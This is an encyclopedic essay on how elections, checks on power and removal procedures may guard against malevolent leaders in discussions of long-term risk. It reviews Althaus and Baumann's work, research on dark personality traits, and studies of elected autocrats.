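# Political institutions as safeguards against malevolent leaders in long-term risk

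## What Althaus and Baumann argue about malevolent leaders and political institutions

Political institutions are the rules and bodies through which a society picks its rulers, limits what they can do and replaces them, such as elections, courts, legislatures, parties and term limits. Much of political thought concerns how to keep power out of the wrong hands. A small literature that began in 2020 applies this concern to leaders with callous or cruel personalities and the damage they could do to humanity's long-term future. It addresses existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

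Institutions can protect against such leaders at three stages: selection, constraint and removal. Selection affects how likely malevolent people are to reach office. Constraints, such as courts, legislatures and officials who can refuse an order, limit what a leader can do once there. Removal ends a leader's time in office through means such as elections, party votes, impeachment and term limits. A country may do well at one stage and badly at another, so each needs its own evidence.

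The literature starts with *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay that researchers David Althaus and Tobias Baumann posted in April 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. They argue that malevolent people in power threaten the long-term future, most of all if they control advanced AI, and that work on reducing their influence deserves more attention.

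### Malevolence and the dark tetrad

Malevolence in this sense is a strong tendency to disregard or disvalue the well-being of others. Althaus and Baumann describe it using the dark tetrad, four overlapping personality traits that psychologists have studied extensively. Machiavellianism involves manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, indifference to morality, and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissism combines inflated self-importance with an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy involves boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy or guilt. Sadism, which the better-known "dark triad" leaves out, means taking pleasure in other people's pain.

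People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a single disposition, the Dark Factor of Personality, underlies this pattern. It resembles g, the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The Dark Factor also includes egoism, spitefulness and moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing). Dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and psychiatry has no established treatment for them. If that is right, a country cannot count on a cruel leader becoming less cruel in office.

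Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a matter of degree. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but very few would kill former friends to consolidate power. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits.

### From personality to long-term risk

Althaus and Baumann first claim that malevolent people often reach power. Their examples include Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung and Pol Pot. They add that malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do.

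Historical cases suggest how much harm malevolent leaders do. Between them, Hitler, Mao and Stalin had a direct part in the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the Great Terror. Biographers also report personal cruelty that no policy required. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

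Althaus and Baumann concede that this shows at most a correlation. Historians may notice dark traits in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did more good. To show that personality matters independently, they point to people who held power in fairly autocratic systems and used it better: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians also judge those men's characters partly by what they did with power. Althaus and Baumann say that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable but hard to carry out on people long dead.

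Althaus and Baumann extend their argument from past atrocities to the long-term future, conjecturing that malevolent leaders worsen several broad risk factors. Such leaders would spread extremist ideologies, make great-power wars and arms races more likely, act recklessly in situations like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and weaken public institutions through corruption, censorship and internal conflict. They could also help bring about a global totalitarian regime and with it lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse. Contributors to the EA Forum's reference page on malevolence therefore regard it as a risk factor rather than a distinct kind of risk.

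Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and say they are "only somewhat confident" in them. On war, their footnotes cite a study of actual leaders, which found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But for several other links, they draw conclusions about rulers from findings about ordinary people. For example, people with dark traits tend to favor social hierarchy, so they infer that malevolent leaders will probably prefer policies that increase inequality. They base their claim about trust in government on a finding that scandals lower trust and their own guess that malevolent politicians cause more scandals.

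The most extreme scenarios involve transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A risk-loving leader of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system whose goals conflict with human interests. A leader who is more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining might turn a dispute into a catastrophe. Sadists could use new technology to cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Althaus and Baumann also imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind onto a computer, which could let a dictator live forever. Permanent rule by such a person would be an existential risk because it would rule out any better future, and an s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

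Althaus and Baumann call the specific scenarios "necessarily speculative". They attribute many of the world's biggest problems mainly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination rather than malevolence.

### The passage on political institutions

Althaus and Baumann devote only a few paragraphs of their essay to political remedies. They first argue for norms under which voters, parties and companies refuse to promote highly malevolent people, even those who would serve their interests. They also argue that political instability, especially revolution, seems to help malevolent people rise, because anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage. Democracies, by contrast, "plausibly select for more trustworthy, predictable and benevolent leaders". Promoting democracy and stability therefore seems valuable to them, though they consider the area "rather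 crowded".

For established democracies, Althaus and Baumann suggest reducing polarisation and rewarding cooperation between parties, possibly through electoral reform. They would also like to see more women in leadership, since dark traits are significantly more common among men. In a footnote, they note that rulers chosen by lottery or hereditary succession would be exactly as likely to be malevolent as the general population. That could be an improvement on fierce competition, if competition favours the ruthless.

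Althaus and Baumann end the passage by suggesting that societies have probably already found and adopted many of the promising political measures against malevolent people "rising to power", such as checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself. This conflates selection, which determines who wins office, with constraints, which limit what the winner can do. Checks and balances and the separation of powers are constraints and do little to determine who wins. Almost everything else in the passage concerns selection, and removal is only implied, because democracies hold elections.

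Althaus and Baumann do not discuss term limits in the main text or in Appendix A, where they answer objections. The case for term limits as a safeguard comes from political science, where scholars study them as a limit on all rulers, not only malevolent ones.

### Why the authors prefer screening tests

Althaus and Baumann put more weight on "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, tests that a clever, dishonest person could not easily game. Psychologists now measure dark traits mostly with interviews and questionnaires, and a strategic liar can defeat both. The usual tests also measure something somewhat different from malevolence. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a widely used 20-item scale, has one group of items for cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another for impulsiveness, reactive anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann suspect that the most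 dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, since self-control helps them escape notice.

Althaus and Baumann consider a few ways to improve screening for malevolence. Assessors could question former colleagues and associates, though a manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Brain imaging might one day reveal pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of others in pain. That would take substantial scientific progress, and researchers who trained such a test on diagnosed psychopaths would only have data from those who had been caught.

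Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test for malevolence could create common knowledge about a leader's character. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, but supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander and accusers risked reprisals. A trusted test could settle the matter publicly, much as an experiment can settle a scientific dispute. Althaus and Baumann compare its role to that of a security clearance, for which officials already interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. They think the test could be worthwhile even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it.

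Althaus and Baumann also list the dangers of testing political leaders for malevolent traits. A government could label its opponents psychopaths, any real test would misclassify some people, and judging candidates by innate traits may be unfair discrimination. The conditions they set are a deeper difficulty, since they include strong norms of using the test on political leaders and wide trust in its accuracy. Someone independent would have to administer it, and parties or voters would have to act on the result. Countries that can arrange this already have fairly healthy institutions, so a test looks more like an addition to political safeguards than a substitute for them.

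Althaus and Baumann are even more cautious about genetic selection. They think selecting against dark traits could matter if people come to use genetic enhancement, but they do not advocate enhancement itself. They warn that rulers could breed out rebelliousness under the label of "antisocial tendencies", and they think public advocacy would be premature.

### Personality or ideology

In Appendix A, Althaus and Baumann grant much of the objection that ideologies and social conditions drive atrocities and that the leader's personality is secondary. They accept that instability and the absence of the rule of law produce dictatorships in the first place, and that power may corrupt people who were not malevolent at the start. They write that fascism, violent communism and religious fundamentalism have "plausibly had a much bigger impact on history" than leaders' personalities.

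Althaus and Baumann still focus on personality, partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stability and the rule of law. That argument is about where extra effort goes furthest, but their other arguments address causes. Surveys find that people with dark traits are more drawn to extremism and readier to endorse political violence. Leaders who share an ideology can also act very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm, while Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung each reshaped the doctrine they had inherited into something worse. Psychopathy also strongly predicts homicide, and if it helps cause single murders, it probably plays some part in mass ones.

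The Soviet comparison is the most interesting of these for the study of institutions. Khrushchev and Gorbachev differed from Stalin in character, but they also governed in different decades and under different pressures, so character may not fully explain their milder records.

Althaus later moved some way towards the objection. In an undated note in *David Althaus's Shortform*, he wrote that most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders and demand excessive punishment for them, which he called "perhaps even more worrisome" than the tastes of sadists. In February 2026 Althaus and co-authors posted *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the EA Forum. They define fanaticism by a "fanatical triad" of absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

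By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo and the First World War. They also sorted about 253 million deaths from mass violence by motive and by regime:

| Category | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 69% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 30% |
| Democracies | under 3% |

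The motive and regime categories overlap, since most fanatical killing happened under totalitarian rule. The authors say that they are not historians and that many of the classifications are debatable. They count only intentional killing, which excludes the roughly 30 million famine deaths of Mao's Great Leap Forward that the 2020 essay listed among the harms of malevolent leaders. The low figure for democracies is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from institutions and how much from wealth, culture or other things democracies tend to share.

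Malevolence and fanaticism overlap but are not the same. Many fanatics are sincere and would die for their cause, while malevolent people are mostly out for themselves. However, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have very high levels of dark traits, and their followers are too devoted to notice. The authors' survey found some evidence of a link among ordinary people. It asked 1,084 people in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, humans should create it to punish evil people forever. Agreement correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. These correlations are modest and come from online samples answering a very abstract question.

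A personality test would miss the sincere fanatic, but democratic institutions obstruct both fanatics and malevolent leaders. The 2026 authors argue that an autocrat who wants total control mainly needs to strengthen existing machinery, whereas a would-be totalitarian in a democracy has to dismantle a system of checks and overcome what citizens expect of their government. They add that these barriers are imperfect, since Hitler, after a failed coup, entered parliament and destroyed German democracy from within. When a reader pointed out that the Nazis had risen in a fairly liberal society, the reply from the authors' side cited the weaknesses of the Weimar constitution, the politicians who thought they could control Hitler, and economic collapse. On that account, both the quality of the institutions and the conduct of the people who run them matter.

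### Is political work too crowded?

A reader who worked on improving government institutions in the United Kingdom objected to how little the 2020 essay said about politics. The reader wrote that calling political work crowded was a bit like calling AI safety crowded because many groups are building AI. Many organisations promote democracy, the reader argued, but few ask which features of a democracy would stop a malevolent leader, and the reader saw little sign of anyone in British institutional reform asking this. The comment listed measures the essay had left out: routine feedback from colleagues as people rise in politics, elections for parties instead of individual leaders, less dependence on candidates' personal fundraising, a second chamber, independent regulators, protection for whistle-blowers and limits on emergency powers.

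Althaus replied that he and Baumann had not meant to dismiss politics. He gave "our lack of knowledge in this space" as the main reason they had written so little about it, and said they had hoped for comments like this one. The reader later admitted having no strong view on how useful any of the listed ideas would be. The exchange showed that "crowded" had been a first impression from outside the field, but it did not establish that these measures work.

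Another reader, by contrast, argued that if courts, elections and transparency already keep malevolent people from doing much harm in modern democracies, then screening tests and the essay's other proposals matter less. The reader added that the essay's historical examples come mostly from places without such institutions. One of the authors agreed that stable, well-functioning democracies would benefit substantially less, but saw room for improvement even there. The same author said that structural reforms seemed more promising overall. The essay had focused on other measures because not everyone is well placed to work on structural reforms, and because neglected areas may still offer easier gains.

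The 2026 post takes a similar position but gives more attention to politics. It says that safeguarding US democracy "seems crucial" because the United States leads in AI, and it discusses proportional representation as a way to make demonising opponents less rewarding. Yet it argues that no political or societal intervention scores exceptionally highly on importance, tractability and neglectedness combined. It presents AI-related measures, such as preventing coups that rely on AI, as more promising. It adds that so much money already goes into political work that making this work even slightly more effective could be valuable.

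The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which ranks global problems by similar criteria, now gives malevolence a modest place. The EA Forum's reference page, *Risks from malevolent actors*, still reports the organisation's rating as "potential highest priority area", but 80,000 Hours' own profile of the same name labels the problem "Sometimes recommended". The profile is exploratory, and the organisation knows of very little work on the topic and of fewer high-impact openings than in its top problems. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* does not include malevolent actors among its main entries, though it places the use of AI to seize and hold power near the top.

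80,000 Hours added that entry in June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the staff explained that it replaced an earlier one on stable totalitarianism because small groups could gain dangerous amounts of control without building a traditional totalitarian state. They also removed "improving institutional decision making" from the list, along with other broad approaches that they found hard to rank against specific problems, but said they still thought it very important.

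## Whether elections keep malevolent people out of office

Malevolent people tend to try harder than others to gain power and may be better at winning it. Voters, parties, journalists and rival candidates may find them out and reject them. Elections keep them out of office only to the extent that this scrutiny outweighs their ambition and skill.

### Who seeks power and who wins it

Psychologists have found fairly consistent links between dark traits and ambition. *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a 2025 paper on status-seeking, reviews studies in which people high in dark triad traits report stronger desires for power, rank and leadership.

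The evidence on malevolent people's ability to win power is more mixed. *What is malevolence?*, a later EA Forum post by Althaus and two co-authors, distinguishes the psychopathic traits that help a career from those that wreck it. Impulsive, antisocial behaviour is associated with prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness, while callousness is associated with superficial charm, boldness and a willingness to manipulate. Narcissists often make an excellent first impression, though people may tire of them after getting to know them. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work. Any advantage in winning power therefore probably belongs to callous people with good self-control.

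Jürgen Maier and colleagues gave 1,632 candidates in German state elections a six-item questionnaire about their own dark traits. According to *What is malevolence?*, the candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. The age difference probably does not explain the gap, since younger candidates scored higher than older ones. By contrast, *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) cites a survey in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. Both results depend on politicians describing themselves frankly.

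### How common dark traits are

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 16 samples containing 11,497 adults, all from Western countries. The individual samples gave rates anywhere from 0 to 21%, and the pooled estimates have wide margins of error:

| Group or measure | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
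|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and its short version only | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |

The 12.9% figure is weak evidence that psychopaths are concentrated in top positions, because it comes from only three samples, totaling 668 people, and none consisted of politicians. One consisted of 203 American managers and executives. The others were Australian purchasing professionals and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs.

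Which overall figure to use depends on the instrument. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the strictest, gives weight to criminal behaviour, so it may miss callous people who stay out of trouble. *What is malevolence?* prefers the 4.5% estimate for that reason. But looser tests can include too many people. In two of the student samples, people counted as psychopathic if they scored three or more on at least half of 16 questionnaire items. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to 682 people, and all six gave low rates.

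Estimates of how common narcissism is depend just as much on how strictly it is diagnosed. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder when only one symptom had to cause problems in their lives. The figure fell to 1.0% when researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or impairment.

A high score on such a test does not mean someone is as malevolent as Stalin. In the largest public dataset on the Dark Factor, which covers over 37,000 people from more than 30 countries, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Most of these people presumably had a particular enemy in mind or were venting. A score above a cut-off shows that someone is more callous than most people, but not that they would kill to keep power. Strategic liars can also score low. The share of people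 who would be dangerous as rulers is therefore unknown, and 4.5% is only a proxy for it.

### How strong a filter has to be

A simple calculation illustrates the problem that elections have to overcome. Suppose a share *p* of the population is malevolent and malevolent people are *r* times as likely as others to reach office. Their share of leaders is then *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 4.5% and *r* at 3, malevolent people make up about 12.4% of leaders (0.135 / 1.09). An institution that halves their chances lowers *r* to 1.5 and their share to 6.6%. That is a large improvement, but picking a citizen at random would lower the share further, to 4.5%. To do better than that, the institution has to cut malevolent people's chances by more than two-thirds. With the stricter 1.2% estimate of *p*, their share is 3.5% without the institution and 1.8% with it.

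The threefold advantage is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. For simplicity, the calculation also treats malevolence as either present or absent. If a country has ten successive leaders, each chosen independently, the chance that at least one is malevolent is about 73% if each has a 12.4% chance of being malevolent, 50% if each has a 6.6% chance, and 37% under a random draw. Even a country that screens its leaders fairly well should therefore expect to need its other defences.

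### Whether democracies choose better leaders

Althaus and Baumann claim that democracies select more benevolent leaders. They cite *Let us now praise great men* (2001), in which the political scientists Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack argue that individual leaders matter in international politics. Byman and Pollack reason from historical cases and do not measure leaders' characters. Althaus and Baumann's claim has some logic, because a candidate in a democracy usually has to win many people's trust in public over several years, while opponents look for faults.

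In *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol compared more than 1,400 national leaders who held office between 1848 and 2004. After accounting for differences between countries and years, they found that democracies were about 20% more likely to select highly educated leaders. This suggests that democracies do filter for some qualities. However, education is at best a proxy for competence and a poor guide to kindness, as Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who trained as an eye doctor, illustrates.

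Jeff Colgan's 2013 work on revolutionary leaders bears more directly on character. According to *What is malevolence?*, Colgan argues that revolutionary politics selects for ambition, ruthlessness and tolerance of risk. Countries that change their rulers by peaceful election avoid this selection, but so do stable autocracies, so his argument favours stability at least as much as democracy. Elections may also filter out malevolent candidates less well when politics is turbulent, since there is some evidence that narcissism helps candidates most at such times.

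None of these three works compares how callous leaders are under different political systems. Democracies may well select less callous leaders, but the case for this is indirect.

### Elected leaders with dark traits

The research of Nai and Toros shows that elections do not reliably keep such people out. They used a survey in which more than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates from 81 elections held between June 2016 and July 2019. Nai and Toros picked out 14 who had won power and whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were:

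| Trait | 14 elected autocrats | 143 other candidates | The 59 right-wing candidates among those others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The autocrats scored higher on all three traits. When they are compared only with right-wing candidates, the gaps shrink by between a third and a half, and the difference in Machiavellianism becomes only marginally significant. Part of the original gaps may therefore reflect the candidates' ideology or that of the experts who rated them, who leaned somewhat to the left. On average, about six experts rated each candidate, using only two questions per trait. Nai and Toros selected the 14 autocrats separately from the ratings, but journalists' portrayals could have influenced both the selection and the ratings.

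Nai and Toros compared candidates only with other candidates, not with the general population or with rulers who came to power in other ways. Their results show that some people with apparently dark traits win elections, but not whether elections favour them.

*The electoral success of angels and demons* (Nai, 2019) covers 122 candidates in 55 national elections. Candidates did better if experts rated them higher on psychopathy, conscientiousness or openness to experience. According to *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), one extra point on the psychopathy scale was associated with a 6% higher vote share. Narcissism helped some right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism made no significant difference. However, the survey's organisers contacted experts in the week after each election, so the experts already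 knew who had won and may have seen the winners as bolder and more ruthless for that reason.

Studies of American presidents have a similar problem with hindsight. Biographers and other specialists rated 42 presidents on a general personality questionnaire, and psychologists later used the ratings to estimate dark traits (summarised by Smith and colleagues). In 2012, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues found that "fearless dominance", the bold and socially confident side of psychopathy, correlated with better overall performance, persuasiveness and crisis management. Impulsive antisocial tendencies correlated with bad character and congressional impeachment resolutions. In 2013, Ashley Watts and colleagues linked grandiose narcissism to winning the popular vote and to historians' ratings of greatness, but also to unethical conduct and impeachment. In a later study of 19 presidents, the three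 who scored highest on narcissism, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, had started about half of the international disputes.

These findings suggest that American voters reward confidence and boldness, which psychologists count among the dark traits although neither requires cruelty. They do not show that voters reward callousness for its own sake, but voters who choose a leader for boldness may also get a callous one.

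### What voters notice and what they excuse

Most voters dislike dark traits when they see them in a candidate. Smith and colleagues describe a survey of 1,064 Americans in which people who saw more dark traits in Donald Trump or Joe Biden liked that candidate less, even after the researchers controlled for party loyalty. Strong Republicans who thought Trump was psychopathic became less willing to vote.

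Nai's *Populist voters like dark politicians* (2022) found that people with strongly populist attitudes were more drawn to candidates with dark traits. Althaus and Baumann raise the "frightening possibility" that some people want their leaders to be at least moderately malevolent. They cite the good reputations of Stalin in Russia and Mao in China, though they acknowledge that propaganda explains part of this.

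Partisanship probably weakens elections as a filter against malevolent candidates more than any taste for cruelty among voters does. In *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, Jose, Roseman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Trump voters and 154 Clinton voters after the 2016 election. Each group saw strong psychopathic tendencies in the other side's candidate and weak ones in its own. If this is typical, voters mostly detect malevolence in candidates they would not have voted for anyway.

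In another survey from the same election, Clinton and Trump voters gave Trump surprisingly similar ratings on a questionnaire about personality disorders. Clinton voters' ratings put him in the 99th percentile for both sadism and narcissism, while Trump voters' ratings put him in the 98th for sadism and the 94th for narcissism. These ratings are impressions of a public figure, not diagnoses. But if his supporters answered sincerely, they had noticed traits they would normally dislike and voted for him anyway, so better information about his character would not have changed their votes.

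Polarisation could make this worse. Nai and colleagues (2025), in *Ripping the public apart*, matched expert ratings of more than 90 leading candidates with surveys of voters in 40 elections. Voters whose own party had a candidate with darker traits tended to feel more hostile to other parties. The data cannot show which came first. If such candidates increase hostility, they may also make their supporters less willing to listen to accusations against them.

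Rater bias affects this whole field. Smith and colleagues found that 80% of the 40 studies they reviewed relied at least partly on outside observers, and almost half reported findings about Trump. Experts know more than most voters, but they too have political views and mostly know politicians through the media.

### Why dark traits are hard to detect

Even people who met dictators face to face have misjudged them. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. Winston Churchill recognized that mistake, then added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Harry Truman also had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann, who collected these remarks, note that such statements may have been diplomatic. But many well-informed people with no alliance to protect also admired dictators, including George Bernard Shaw, H. G. Wells and Jean-Paul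 Sartre.

Malevolent people can be hard to recognize because they deliberately conceal their traits. They may also sincerely hold moral beliefs. *What is malevolence?* gives the examples of Stalin, who repeatedly risked prison for communism, and Hitler, who tried to put his colleagues off meat by describing the suffering of animals. Observers who take idealism as proof of good character will not recognize such people as malevolent. Narcissists may also believe their own story, in which case they show none of the signs of lying.

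Rivals and journalists have a strong incentive to dig up a candidate's past, and they often find something. Althaus and Baumann doubt that this is enough to keep malevolent people out of office, since only very strong evidence seems to sway partisans. Voters also have trouble judging which accusations to believe. Smith and colleagues report that candidates with darker traits campaign more negatively and make more attacks on their opponents' character. The more malevolent candidate may therefore make the strongest accusations.

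### Lotteries, hereditary rule and peer assessment

Choosing rulers by lot, an option that Althaus and Baumann raise, would remove the competition that may favour the ruthless. In the illustration above, a lottery does better than a weak electoral filter and worse than a strong one, so which system selects better depends on how strongly elections filter out malevolent candidates, which nobody knows. A lottery also would not select for competence.

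A lottery looks safer for filling an assembly than for choosing one ruler. On the 4.5% estimate, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random would have four or five malevolent members, far too few to outvote the rest. A single ruler drawn the same way would have a 4.5% chance of being malevolent, and there would be no other members to outvote them.

Althaus and Baumann treat hereditary rule as equally neutral, which is doubtful. Dark traits are partly genetic, and many dynasties began with someone who fought for the throne. The founder's children are therefore probably more likely than average to have these traits, although the difference should fade over generations. Heirs may also have to compete with ruthless relatives.

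Peer assessment would keep elections but add an earlier check. Before promoting someone, a party would ask people who had worked with them what they were like. Colleagues have an advantage over voters because they see how someone behaves in private and after the charm has worn off. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of corporate managers in which those with psychopathic traits got negative reviews from subordinates but sometimes high appraisals from supervisors. A party that consults only its senior figures may therefore be relying on the people a manipulator tries hardest to impress.

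The little evidence from politics is less encouraging. In a British study, 231 local politicians completed a test of Machiavellianism, and other people rated the performance of 178 of them. The more Machiavellian politicians did not get significantly worse ratings. They may have hidden their methods well, or their colleagues may have thought them good at the job. Political colleagues are also often rivals or allies, with reasons to damage or protect the person they rate. A party that wanted to learn about a politician's character would have to ask subordinates directly about honesty and cruelty, and protect them from reprisals.

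## How checks on power and term limits contain a malevolent leader

Elections will sometimes put a malevolent person in office. The country's safety then depends on how much power that person has and how soon others can take it away.

### How people can block a harmful order

No ruler carries out a purge or a massacre alone. A legislature may have to approve the money, judges may have to accept that the order is legal, officials have to plan it, and soldiers or police have to act on it. A refusal by any of them can stop the order or at least slow it. This works best when these people do not owe their jobs to the leader, because a leader who can dismiss generals at will can keep replacing them until one obeys.

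Security forces have helped to end regimes by refusing orders to repress. Political scientist Rivera Celestino (2012), in *Violence Breeds Violence*, cites the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the East European revolutions of 1989 as examples. But security forces can also disobey good leaders. Rivera Celestino points out that police who learned abusive methods under a dictatorship may keep using them under elected leaders who oppose such abuse.

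### Evidence from leaders who died in office

If checks on power work, it should matter less who leads a country that has them. This is hard to test because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after they leave may have nothing to do with them. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, and they had usable growth data for 57 of the rest.

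For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They then calculated

*J* = the average of (change in growth)² / (variance of such changes expected from the country's ordinary ups and downs).

*J* should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31 for all 57 deaths and 1.62 for autocrats. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points in autocracies. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. They found no detectable effect in democracies.

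Among autocracies, leaders' deaths had particularly strong effects in countries without political parties and no effect in countries with them. The effects were also much stronger in countries without a legislature. These comparisons rest on small numbers of deaths, but they suggest that even an autocrat is less free to act when other organised groups share power.

Jones and Olken acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate constraint from selection and removal, because countries that have one tend to have the others. Their method also detects only differences between successive leaders. If democracies keep electing similar people, a leader's death will change little, however powerful the office is. The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

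Growth is also a poor measure of cruelty. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are so rare that their data might not have shown one. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a death, which suggests that unconstrained power lets good leaders do more good and bad leaders do more harm. Checks probably prevent some of that good along with the harm, which is a reasonable tradeoff for anyone worried mainly about catastrophes.

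### How democratic a country has to be

Research on repression deals more directly with the harms that malevolent leaders cause. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, studied the years 1976 to 1996 and found that more democracy had no effect on human rights violations until a country passed a certain threshold, after which violations fell roughly in line with each further step towards democracy. Rivera Celestino puts the threshold at 8 on the Polity scale, a standard measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. Jones and Olken counted every country above 0 as a democracy, so their democratic group could include countries below this threshold.

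Partial reform may therefore do little to stop a cruel ruler. Political Violence at Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) cites Morocco, where the constitutional referendum and parliamentary elections of 2011 opened up politics too little to reduce repression. This is in some tension with the finding that parties and legislatures matter even in autocracies. One possible explanation is that party bosses and compliant legislators defend their own economic interests but have little reason to protect dissidents.

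In a later book covering 137 countries, Davenport found that participation and competition in elections reduced abuses the most. Democracy did more to prevent violence against people, such as torture and killing, than restrictions on civil liberties. However, political conflict could overwhelm the effect. Other research that Rivera Celestino reviews found that voting rights and a free press make governments more likely to stop torturing, but not while they face armed insurgents.

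Voters may reward repression when they feel threatened. In Peru, guerrilla attacks lowered approval of President Alan García, who denounced army abuses, and raised support for his successor, Alberto Fujimori, who tolerated those abuses. This is a serious weakness in relying on voters as a check, because a malevolent leader can provoke or exaggerate a threat.

### Why a malevolent leader might not kill

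A commenter on Althaus and Baumann's essay suggested that malevolent leaders have little to gain from killing in democracies but a lot to gain in some dictatorships. The commenter thought Abraham Lincoln and Richard Nixon seemed to have many malevolent traits but mostly refrained from political killings. A dictator who kills a rival may remove the only person able to overthrow him, whereas a president who did so would risk prison, and the rival's party would nominate someone else. On this account, institutions can prevent atrocities even when they fail to keep cruel people out of office.

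Another participant thought that democracies probably do both and suggested Nixon as a case study, but had not yet looked into his personality. Neither president is a clear case. Specialists rated Nixon as one of the most narcissistic presidents, but that doesn't show he was cruel, and the evidence offered for Lincoln was only an impression. The incentives also protect some people better than others. Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia, whose people had no vote in American elections.

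### Removing a leader before the term ends

Voters can remove a leader only at an election, which may be years away, but a party can replace its own prime minister sooner. The reader who criticised the 2020 essay for saying too little about politics noted that Conservative members of the British parliament could drop Boris Johnson whenever they judged him unfit, whereas Republicans could not do this to Donald Trump. Johnson's party forced him to resign in 2022. Lesotho's Prime Minister Thabane also had to resign under pressure from his own party, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy.

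Presidents usually serve a guaranteed fixed term. According to International IDEA's guide *Removal of Presidents*, many constitutions allow earlier removal only on exceptional grounds and through special procedures. In the United States, the Senate can convict an impeached president only by a two-thirds vote, and it has never done so. Nixon resigned in 1974 before the House of Representatives voted on his impeachment.

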